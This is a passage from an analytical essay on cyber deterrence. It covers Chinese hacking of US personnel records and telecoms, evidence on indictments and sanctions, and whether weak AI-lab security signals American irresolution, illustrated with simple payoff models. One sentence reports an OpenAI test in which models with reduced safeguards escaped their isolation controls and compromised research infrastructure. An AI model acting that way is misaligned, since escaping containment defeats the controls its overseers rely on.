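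At the September hearing, Clapper said that he would not necessarily call the theft an attack. He considered it espionage, which the United States also practised, and he reminded the senators that people who live in glass houses shouldn't throw stones. McCain called this "astounding". Clapper expected the damage to last for years, because the records might help China identify American intelligence officers. But he argued that governments collect this kind of information about each other, and that the new agreement with China did not forbid it.

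The United States had a practical reason to keep the two kinds of theft apart, because it wanted China to accept that a government may spy for its own security but may not steal secrets for its companies. Punishing China for spying on the American government would have undermined that distinction. Not everyone in the administration was comfortable treating the theft as routine. Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, listed it with two other recent intrusions that he said were "not just espionage of convenience" but a threat to national security.

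Chinese commercial hacking kept falling after the muted response. It should have picked up if that response had made the United States look irresolute in general. China seems to have treated theft from companies, for which Obama was threatening sanctions, separately from spying on the government, for which he was not. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that the effects of a retreat can spread beyond the original dispute, but this case shows no sign of that.

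There is also little sign that the muted response encouraged more thefts of the same kind. Yoo and Lee report that China's theft of personal data from individuals declined notably after 2017, while its hackers concentrated on multinational companies and military technology. The decline may be partly because China's intelligence service had already copied 21 million background checks and had less need to steal them again.

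Ayotte's claim can be checked against China's conduct at sea. In August 2014 China rejected a proposal from the United States and the Philippines to freeze island-building in the South China Sea. Its commercial hacking began to fall at about the same time, so Beijing was becoming more cautious there while remaining bold at sea. The rejection also came nearly a year before the theft of the personnel records became public, so the weak response to that theft cannot explain the island-building.

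China also appears to have spied on Russia, which it can hardly have thought irresolute after the seizure of Crimea in 2014. In the second half of 2015, Chinese groups sent deceptive emails to what appeared to be Russian defence organisations. Under persistence theory, Russia's military secrets were reason enough to spy on it.

### Salt Typhoon

In the most serious recent case, a Chinese hacking group known as Salt Typhoon broke into at least nine large American telecommunications companies, including Verizon and AT&T. It targeted the phones of leading politicians, among them Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate. Nextgov/FCW's *Salt Typhoon attacks prompt talk of hacking back against China* (2024) reported that the campaign had affected some 80 companies in the United States and abroad.

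Some experts blamed American irresolution. Testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) described the United States as being in a deep "deterrence hole" with China. The witness argued that Beijing was becoming bolder because it had not yet found out what would make Washington retaliate seriously. Earlier that year, James Lewis, a computer security specialist, had similarly said that publicly naming the governments behind hacking had no effect because "they know you're not going to do anything" (quoted in OODA Loop, 2024). At a later hearing, reported by Threat Beat, Jamil Jaffer of George Mason University said that adversaries did not know where America's red lines were. This is a different complaint, because a rival can be unsure what a country forbids and still believe that it would enforce a clear rule.

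The way the hackers got in supports the other explanation. War on the Rocks attributes their success to outdated equipment, weak passwords and security updates left uninstalled for years. The government also knew about the danger. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) describes a June 2022 report, commissioned by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, that found "major structural vulnerabilities" in the national networks. The agency withheld the report for four years. Senator Ron Wyden argued that publishing it earlier would have given Congress time to impose security standards and prevent the intrusions. That may be too hopeful, because one weakness the report identified, an old system for routing calls between networks, helped the hackers with reconnaissance but was not how they got in.

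Salt Typhoon also targeted countries other than the United States. CSIS's *Communications Networks Safety and Security* describes it as the latest part of a long Chinese effort, affecting more than two dozen countries. This counts somewhat against irresolution as the explanation, because it would be surprising if China thought so many governments lacked resolve. It does not rule that explanation out, though, since most of them had probably done little to punish Chinese hacking.

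The United States has imposed some punishment for the Salt Typhoon intrusions but has done little to improve its security rules. In January 2025, the Treasury sanctioned a Chinese company over the intrusions, according to PubKGroup's *Treasury Sanctions Chinese Cybersecurity Company, Affiliate for Salt Typhoon Hacks*. The Federal Communications Commission later withdrew its new security rules for telecommunications companies. One of its commissioners told CyberScoop that those rules were the only meaningful regulatory response she had seen. Supporters of the withdrawal pointed to laws requiring companies to remove Chinese equipment, but that equipment does not appear to have been involved in the intrusions.

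Even the campaign to remove Chinese firms was incomplete. A congressional investigation found that three Chinese state-owned companies still had equipment, data-centre space and network connections in the United States (DiMolfetta 2026, *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*). In September 2026, two senators introduced a telecommunications security bill, but the practices it would establish are voluntary (The Record, *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks*).

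Nobody outside the intelligence agencies can say what effect this had on China. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said in December 2025 that he believed the hackers were "still inside", but that different agencies were giving him conflicting assessments (Washington Examiner, *Mark Warner concerned remnants of Chinese Salt Typhoon hack ‘still inside’ government*, 2025). If the hackers are still inside, both explanations would have predicted it, since the United States neither punished China heavily nor made its companies secure their networks. The case does show that persistent engagement, in use since 2018, did not keep Chinese hackers out of American phone networks.

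A threat that a government does not carry out may do more harm than no threat. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Cyber Redlines and China* argues that this happened with ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's computers and demand payment. The US government had promised consequences but failed to impose them when attacks increased again by 2023, which the institute says let the criminals continue with impunity. But Russia had invaded Ukraine in the meantime, and the US had turned to punishing it for the war. Moscow also had less reason to restrain criminals who attacked Americans, whatever those criminals thought of Washington's resolve.

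### Studies of indictments, exposure and sanctions

Hinck and Maurer collected 24 American criminal cases since 2014 that involved, or probably involved, foreign governments' hacking or online influence campaigns. Seven cases concerned China, seven Iran, six Russia, three Syria and one North Korea. Only 6 per cent of the 93 people named had been arrested. Hinck and Maurer judged the effect on those governments' behaviour unclear. Indictments have other uses, such as satisfying victims who want the government to act. American banks had demanded a public response before prosecutors charged a group of Iranian hackers in 2016.

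The security company CrowdStrike found in 2019 that several groups whose members the United States had indicted showed no sign of slowing down, according to TechTarget. But CrowdStrike could not know how active the groups would have been without the indictments, which may still have had some effect. Simply comparing hacking before and after charges could overstate their effect, because governments tend to act when hacking is at its worst and it may decline afterwards anyway.

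Comparing countries by how often the United States has punished them does not help much. FDD (2020) counted 30 American sanctions and indictments against Iranian hackers but only six against North Koreans, although the North Korean attacks were more sophisticated and did more damage. One possible reason is that there were fewer North Koreans to name, so the count may reflect what investigators could find out more than how firm the government was.

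Public exposure seems to have had more effect when it was new. When the security company Mandiant identified a Chinese army hacking group in 2013, the group shut down immediately, according to Dark Reading's *Disclosure Does Little to Dissuade Cyber Spies*. Hackers who are exposed now are more likely to switch servers and continue. The wider effect was limited even in 2013, since FireEye still counted more than 70 active Chinese intrusions 14 months later.

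The most careful test of exposure examines the technical clues that security companies publish, such as the addresses of servers that hackers use. Bouwman, Ethembabaoglu and colleagues (2025), in *Can IOCs Impose Cost?*, took clues from two leading companies and searched a large record of network traffic for the same servers up to 150 days before and after publication. Hackers had already abandoned most of the servers by the time the clues appeared, so publication did the hackers little harm. The study did not test whether exposure made a government more cautious about whom it attacked.

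Evidence on sanctions is thinner still. Specialists interviewed for Help Net Security's *Sanctions won't stop cyberattacks, but they can still "bite"* said that the European Union does not adequately track whether the people and organisations it sanctions lose access to money or equipment. Without that tracking, nobody can tell whether sanctions hurt hackers, let alone deter them.

Yoo and Lee have far more data, but on a different question. They examined whether countries under export sanctions of any kind, including controls on advanced technology, spy more on the countries that impose them. Their main analysis covers 711,044 observations from 2001 to 2020, each recording how often one country spied on another through computer networks in one year. It adjusts for rivalry, armed conflict, democracy, internet use and each country's hacking ability. Countries under export sanctions carried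 out about 153 per cent more recorded spying against the countries that imposed them. The estimate is imprecise, and its standard error is compatible with anything from a 20 per cent increase to more than five times as much spying.

Yoo and Lee tried to rule out the possibility that spying causes sanctions by predicting sanctions from the previous year's sanctions, trade dependence and how similarly two countries vote at the United Nations. This works only if those factors affect spying solely through current sanctions, which is doubtful because countries that vote against each other may spy on each other more regardless of sanctions. Yoo and Lee also acknowledge that many intrusions never become public.

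They also found that each additional incident in one year was associated with about a third more spying by the same country against the same victim the next year. It is hard to tell from such data whether the intruder had learned it would go unpunished or had found a reliable way in.

Their main finding matters for choosing a punishment, because some sanctions make stolen technology more valuable. In the earlier example of theft, the rival expected to gain 15 from trying to steal a prize worth 100. Raising the penalty from 60 to 100 would turn that into a loss of 5 and deter the theft. Suppose, however, that the penalty is a ban on selling the rival the same technology, so that a stolen copy is now worth 130. The expected gain becomes

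(0.5 × 130) − (0.5 × 100) − 5 = 10,

and the rival goes ahead. A ban that is already in force for other reasons deters even less, because the rival cannot escape it by giving up theft. The United States began a new phase of export sanctions on China in 2017, and the agreement on commercial hacking broke down the following year.

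## How a rival state would read lax security at an AI lab

A frontier AI lab has more to lose than the victims of the 2010s thefts, who lost trade secrets and personnel files. The conclusions a rival would draw from a lab's security depend partly on how weak that security is and how much of it foreigners can see. The usual scale comes from the research organisation RAND (2024), which defined five security levels by the attackers that a system can probably keep out.

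| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | Some of the measures required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Very few ways to reach the weights, two independent layers of defence |
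| 4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights mostly on a network cut off from the outside world, eight layers |

### How well the labs guard their models

The security reviews that Faisal describes put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 in December 2026. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said that neither had fully reached it. Anthropic objected that RAND made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But in its own August risk report, Anthropic called sophisticated insiders, and state hackers using novel methods, "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It added that no frontier developer met that standard.

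Two incidents in 2026 suggest that the barriers around the best models can fail even when no foreign state is attacking them. In April, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had obtained a key to models they were not supposed to use, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, this access route had been open for several weeks. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any weights. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a test in which the company's models, running with reduced safeguards, got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised part of its research infrastructure.

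Reaching the higher levels will take years. In 2024 RAND did not consider level 5 possible yet, and the first revision of a standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), came out only in May 2026. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk *Security* warned that the industry was not on track to have level 5 available even as an option. Nevo estimates in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that a full-scale level 5 data centre would cost tens of billions of dollars and would probably need government support.

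It is hard to convert a rating of 3 into a probability of theft. The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed deeply about the top of the scale. Some thought the level 3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

### What the warnings argue

People who warn about this gap mostly argue that the models are valuable and easy to steal. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, noted that secure data centres take years to build while models improve in months. He also cited a report by the company Gladstone AI that described attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyse a data centre. He criticised Washington for catching spies only after they had got in, which he thought was too late to protect the technology, but he did not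 argue that this made the United States look timid.

In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, his testimony to a congressional commission, Lohn (2026) also attributed the danger to motive and weak defences. He thought China had had little reason to steal AI until recently. American companies were racing to build the most capable models at any cost, while Chinese companies were trying to reach as many users as possible with cheap models that were good enough. China was also blocking American AI services and had not bought the American chips that Washington had recently allowed it to buy.

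By April 2026, when Lohn testified, the motives were changing. The best models had begun to give an advantage in finding software flaws. Anthropic had not made Mythos publicly available, so China would have to steal it to find out what it could do. The labs also held lists of thousands of unfixed software flaws, which would be valuable to any hacker.

A rival state now has more to gain from breaking into an AI lab than it did then. On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies were a "significant threat" to the systems that keep data secret. According to Faisal, the agency says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read once they can decrypt it. OpenAI and Anthropic responded by restricting access to their cryptography research and moving their plans for new security up to 2027 (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI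 speed up plans for new security to 2027*).

*America's Endangered AI* (2026), an article in *Foreign Affairs*, comes closest to an argument about resolve. It is mostly about weak defences and valuable targets, but it ends by claiming that America's "limited response and failed cyber deterrence have encouraged further aggression". This claim concerns Washington's response to earlier thefts. The article does not argue that poor lab security makes the United States look irresolute, or that China will become bolder about anything other than theft.

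The article's evidence doesn't separate weak punishment from weak security either. It cites a catalogue of more than 300 severe cases of Chinese cyber-espionage and theft between 1995 and 2024. Neither security nor the fear of punishment prevented any of them, so the catalogue can't show which weakness was responsible. One of the article's main examples, the telecommunications company Nortel, was Canadian, so its fate is little evidence of how China saw American resolve.

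The full argument is that a rival sees a badly guarded lab, concludes that the country lacks resolve, and challenges it elsewhere. None of these three warnings includes every step. Senator Ayotte came closer in 2015, but she was talking about the government's response to hacking.

### Separating the opening from the reputation

The earlier inequality for theft, pV − qC − k > 0, shows why the distinction matters. Suppose the value of the prize (V) is 100, the harm from punishment (C) is 50, the cost of an attempt (k) is 5 and the chance of punishment (q) is 0.3. If a lab's security is weak and the chance of success (p) is 0.6, the rival expects to gain 60 − 15 − 5 = 40. If security is strong and p is 0.1, the rival expects to lose 10, even though its opinion of the country's resolve is the same.

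Irresolution lowers q, the rival's estimate of the chance of punishment. If the rival puts that chance at only 5 per cent, even the strong lab becomes worth attacking, because the expected payoff is 10 − 2.5 − 5 = 2.5. An attack on the strong lab is worthwhile whenever the rival's estimate is below 10 per cent.

The weak lab has no such tipping point. Even if punishment were certain, the rival would still expect to gain 60 − 50 − 5 = 5. With these figures, we can't infer from a theft at a weak lab what the thief thought of the country's resolve, because the rival would expect to gain from stealing however resolute it thought the country was. We could infer more from a theft at a strong lab.

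Theft can also become more attractive because the model is more valuable, even if the lab's resolve and security stay the same. If V, the value of the prize, were only 30, stealing from the weak lab would bring an expected loss of 2. Stealing from the strong lab would be worthwhile only if V exceeded 200. This fits Lohn's account, in which China's interest grew as the models became more useful. Security that is adequate for this year's model may therefore be inadequate for one that can break encryption.

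Attacks that take fewer resources have a similar effect. RAND notes that states reuse their hacking tools, so another operation requires much less than the first, and that many attempts together are more likely to succeed than one. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes how a method for running largely autonomous attacks, first documented in a suspected state campaign, had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated.

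Suppose that automation cuts the cost of an attempt from 5 to 1 and the rival tries ten times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds against the strong lab is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65.

If the country punishes the whole campaign at most once, the rival expects to gain 65 − 15 − 10 = 40, the same as from one attempt on the weak lab. In reality the attempts would not be fully independent, because a lab that caught one intruder would look for others.

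### The case for seeing low resolve in a weak lab

A rival may use a lab's security to estimate the chance of being punished for theft. A state that leaves an asset unguarded may seem to value it little, and so seem unlikely to start a trade war if it is stolen. A past retreat can shape a rival's judgement of a country's interests in the same indirect way.

Arnold's complaint supports this reading. He wrote that Americans were still treating the labs as ordinary businesses, even though they were already strategic sites targeted by rival intelligence services. The United States keeps its nuclear weapon designs behind armed guards and security clearances. A foreign official who saw that it protected its best AI models far less carefully might reasonably doubt that it considered them nearly as important.

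An example with invented figures shows how far this inference could go. Suppose a rival thinks a country is equally likely to value its models highly or to value them little. A country that values them highly would punish a theft 50 per cent of the time, and one that values them little would do so 10 per cent of the time, so the rival puts the overall chance of punishment at 30 per cent. Suppose also that labs are badly guarded in 50 per cent of the countries that value their models highly, because the companies are in a hurry, and in 90 per cent of the countries that don't.

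Of 100 such countries, 25 that care and 45 that don't would have weak labs. A rival that sees a weak lab should therefore think there is a 36 per cent chance that the country cares, and lower its estimate of the chance of punishment from 30 to 24 per cent. This drop is modest, and leaves the estimate well above the 10 per cent at which strong labs become tempting. The effect would be much larger if labs in countries that care were nearly always secure, and would disappear if companies neglected security equally whatever their governments valued.

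Even the strongest version of the argument applies mostly to one technology. A country can tolerate the theft of something it thinks unimportant and still fight for its allies. A rival might also decide that Washington doesn't yet understand what the models are worth, in which case the rival should expect a harsher response once Washington does.

### What a rival can see, and who chose it

A rival can draw conclusions from a lab's security only if it knows something about it, and a Chinese official could learn of the labs' weakness from public sources. AI Lab Watch, a website that examines the companies' safety plans, quotes Anthropic's published standard, which excludes "state-sponsored programs that specifically target us". It also notes that Google DeepMind describes its planned protections as recommendations.

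The same official would also see Americans trying to fix the problem. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes labs recruiting from the intelligence agencies. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said in December 2026 that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". A country whose former officials complain about lax security in the newspapers may look slow to act, but it does not look indifferent to what it might lose.

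Most of the laxity is the companies' own choice. Nevo says they spend too little on security because a company bears only a fraction of the harm that a theft would do to the country, and because it falls behind its competitors if it pays for protection and they do not. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Rosen wants companies to isolate their systems and let fewer employees see sensitive information, but these steps could slow the development of new models.

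AI companies are careless about security partly because they are racing to build something they consider enormously valuable. A rival that understood this would expect weak security even in a country that valued AI very highly, so it would treat poor security as weaker evidence that the country places little value on AI.

The US government shares the responsibility because it could require better security and mostly has not. In April 2026, Lohn found few bills, and even fewer laws, that would compel AI companies to protect themselves. The federal agency that might enforce such rules was understaffed after layoffs. Arnold blamed an official policy of minimal oversight. Even OpenAI says governments should require developers to secure their systems. A rival could reasonably conclude that the US government had chosen speed over security.

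But Washington was not backing down when it made that choice, because no rival had demanded that American labs leave their weights poorly protected. In Truman's account of the 1930s, by contrast, the democracies gave in to aggressors' demands. Washington's choice is evidence of how it weighs growth against security, but only indirect evidence of how it would respond to a threat.

The choice also fits poorly with Goldfien and colleagues' two conditions, cost similarity and salience. Better lab security would cost money and cause delays, whereas a war would kill people, and a president is unlikely to care as much about security rules at a private data centre as about an international crisis. Goldfien and colleagues did not test lab security, but it seems closer to the controversial speech, which barely affected a leader's reputation, than to the repression of protests.

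### Other signs of what America values

A rival can judge American interests by more than lab security. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, even though this costs American companies sales. The restrictions are therefore better evidence than a speech would be that Washington cares who leads in AI.

By April 2026, however, the evidence was mixed. Lohn told the commission that the United States had loosened its chip controls in late 2025. Smugglers had also moved billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips to China, and the agency responsible for stopping them was short of money. A rival might have concluded that the United States valued its lead but was not willing to give up much to protect it.

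The government also objects publicly when Chinese companies copy American models. In the September 2026 advisory on distillation, the NSA, CISA and the FBI named six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. The agencies accused them of extracting billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Anthropic separately blamed seven Chinese labs for such campaigns since February 2026, according to CyberScoop.

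The advisory shows that Washington noticed the copying and thought it serious. It recommended defences to American companies but imposed no penalty on the Chinese ones, so a rival reading it would learn more about what the United States values than about what the country would do to protect it. Lohn had told the commission that distillation might not break any existing American law, and that a bill introduced that month might be too weak to change much.

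Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that China threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models. China would have had less reason to make this threat if it had expected no American action. But governments often make such threats and lose little by making them, so this one is weak evidence of how Chinese officials privately judge American resolve.

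In 2024, American prosecutors also charged an individual, the Google engineer Linwei Ding, with stealing more than 2,000 pages of AI trade secrets, including details of the company's chips, and passing them to Chinese companies. Other employees can see from the case that they could go to prison, which may make them harder for a rival to recruit. The case does much less to deter an official in Beijing, whom American courts cannot reach.

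These actions make it harder to believe that the United States places little value on AI, but they leave more doubt about whether it would punish a foreign government for stealing AI. Some also make theft more rewarding, because a rival that can't buy the best chips or use the best models gains more by stealing what it lacks.

### Where irresolution would show

If a rival state sees lax security at a lab only as an opening, the result should be only thefts of models and related secrets, because weak security at a lab does not make territory any easier to seize. If the rival also sees it as a sign of irresolution, the result should include challenges unrelated to AI, because the rival would expect a weaker response wherever it acted.

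Suppose the same rival is considering seizing a disputed reef. The reef is worth 100 to it, the attempt would take resources worth 5 and has an even chance of success, and an armed response would do the rival harm worth 200. If the rival thinks a response is 30 per cent likely, its expected gain is 50 − 60 − 5 = −15, so it leaves the reef alone. The table compares the reef with the lab.

| Lab security | Expected chance of punishment | Gain from stealing the model | Gain from seizing the reef |
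|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 30% | −10 | −15 |
| Weak | 30% | +40 | −15 |
| Strong | 5% | +2.5 | +35 |
| Weak | 5% | +52.5 | +35 |

The rival steals the model in three of the four cases, so an observer can't infer its reasons from the theft alone. The observer can infer them from whether the rival seizes the reef, because it does that only when it expects little punishment.

The table is based on the assumption that whatever the rival learns about punishment for theft applies fully to the reef. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that lessons carried over poorly from one kind of dispute to another, so the real effect would probably be smaller. In the earlier example, seeing a weak lab lowered the expected chance of punishment from 30 to 24 per cent. Even if that whole drop carried over, seizing the reef would still bring a small expected loss. The drop might lead a rival that was already close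 to acting to go ahead, but it would not change what most rivals did.

A rise in both hacking and other hostility would not prove that poor security had damaged a country's reputation. *America's Endangered AI* cites a report by the security company Palo Alto Networks that more than 60 Iranian-aligned hacking groups mobilised after American strikes on Iran began in February 2026. The United States had just shown that it was willing to use force, so the hackers were more likely retaliating than exploiting a reputation for timidity. A useful test would therefore be whether new challenges follow news of weak security at a lab when there has been no new dispute or shift in military power.

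Thefts that continued after labs improved their security would also be ambiguous, because thieves who could no longer reach the weights might steal research methods instead. A separate RAND report found that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Stolen methods could therefore save a rival years of work, and an engineer can memorize some of them before leaving a lab.

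According to the September advisory, the Chinese companies spread their requests across many providers and used a grey market of intermediaries to avoid detection. This is weak evidence about the American government's reputation, because they would have had to hide to keep their access even if they did not fear the government. Stronger evidence would be a rival stealing a model without trying to conceal the theft, provided the gain it expected did not depend on being seen.

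### The response to a known theft

A rival should learn more about a government's resolve from its response to a theft than from the lab's security beforehand, which the company largely chose. The government chooses the response itself, usually knowing that the thief is watching. Punishing another state may also provoke retaliation or damage trade, so it shows more directly what the government is willing to bear.

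We can extend the earlier example to compare the effect of an unpunished theft with that of weak security. Suppose the country discovers 60 per cent of thefts. If it values its models highly, it punishes five out of six of those it discovers, and if it doesn't, one out of six. The overall chances of punishment are then 50 and 10 per cent, as before. Now suppose the rival knows that the country has discovered a theft and done nothing. The rival's estimate of the probability that the country values its models highly falls from one in two to one in six. Its estimate of the chance of punishment next time therefore falls from 30 to 17 per cent, whereas seeing a weak lab lowered it only to 24 per cent.

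If all of that loss carried over to the reef, the rival could expect to gain about 12 by seizing it. If only half did, the rival would still leave the reef alone. So even a muted response to theft invites a challenge elsewhere only if the rival sees the two disputes as closely related. China's behaviour after the theft of the American personnel records gave little sign that it saw such a connection.

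No theft of frontier weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025, so there is no public American response to judge by. The government's silence is also hard to interpret. RAND notes that the most advanced intruders usually go unnoticed for years, and a government that doesn't know about a theft cannot back down over it. A government that does know may retaliate in secret, in which case the thief would know how firm the response was, but the public and other rivals would not.

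*America's Endangered AI* recommends that Washington remove some of this doubt by declaring large-scale theft of AI secrets a strategic attack. Washington would threaten to respond with sanctions, tighter export controls, prosecutions and, if necessary, disruption of the thief's own systems. The declaration would make clear what the United States forbids, which Harvey and Mitton consider one of the conditions for a successful threat. But each time a theft went unpunished, Washington would fail to carry out its threat, and this could happen often while the labs remain easy to rob and their thieves hard to identify.

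Threats would also have to be very severe to make up for weak security. In the theft example, with p at 0.6 and a 30 per cent chance of punishment, the harm from the punishment would have to exceed 183 to deter the thief, nearly four times the original 50. Carrying out a threat that severe would probably harm the United States too, so the rival would have a reason to doubt it.

The deterrence model applies only partly to AI labs. In the model, an aggressor grows bolder because its threats win concessions, but poor lab security involves neither a threat nor a concession. The model applies better after a known theft, when a government has to decide whether to respond. Even then, a firm response may not protect the lab's next AI model if the lab remains easy to rob.

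Better security would work against both an expansionist China and one that steals because it fears falling behind, so the case for it doesn't depend on the deterrence model. Punishment might restrain an expansionist China but lead a fearful one to retaliate, as China has threatened to do in the dispute over its AI models.
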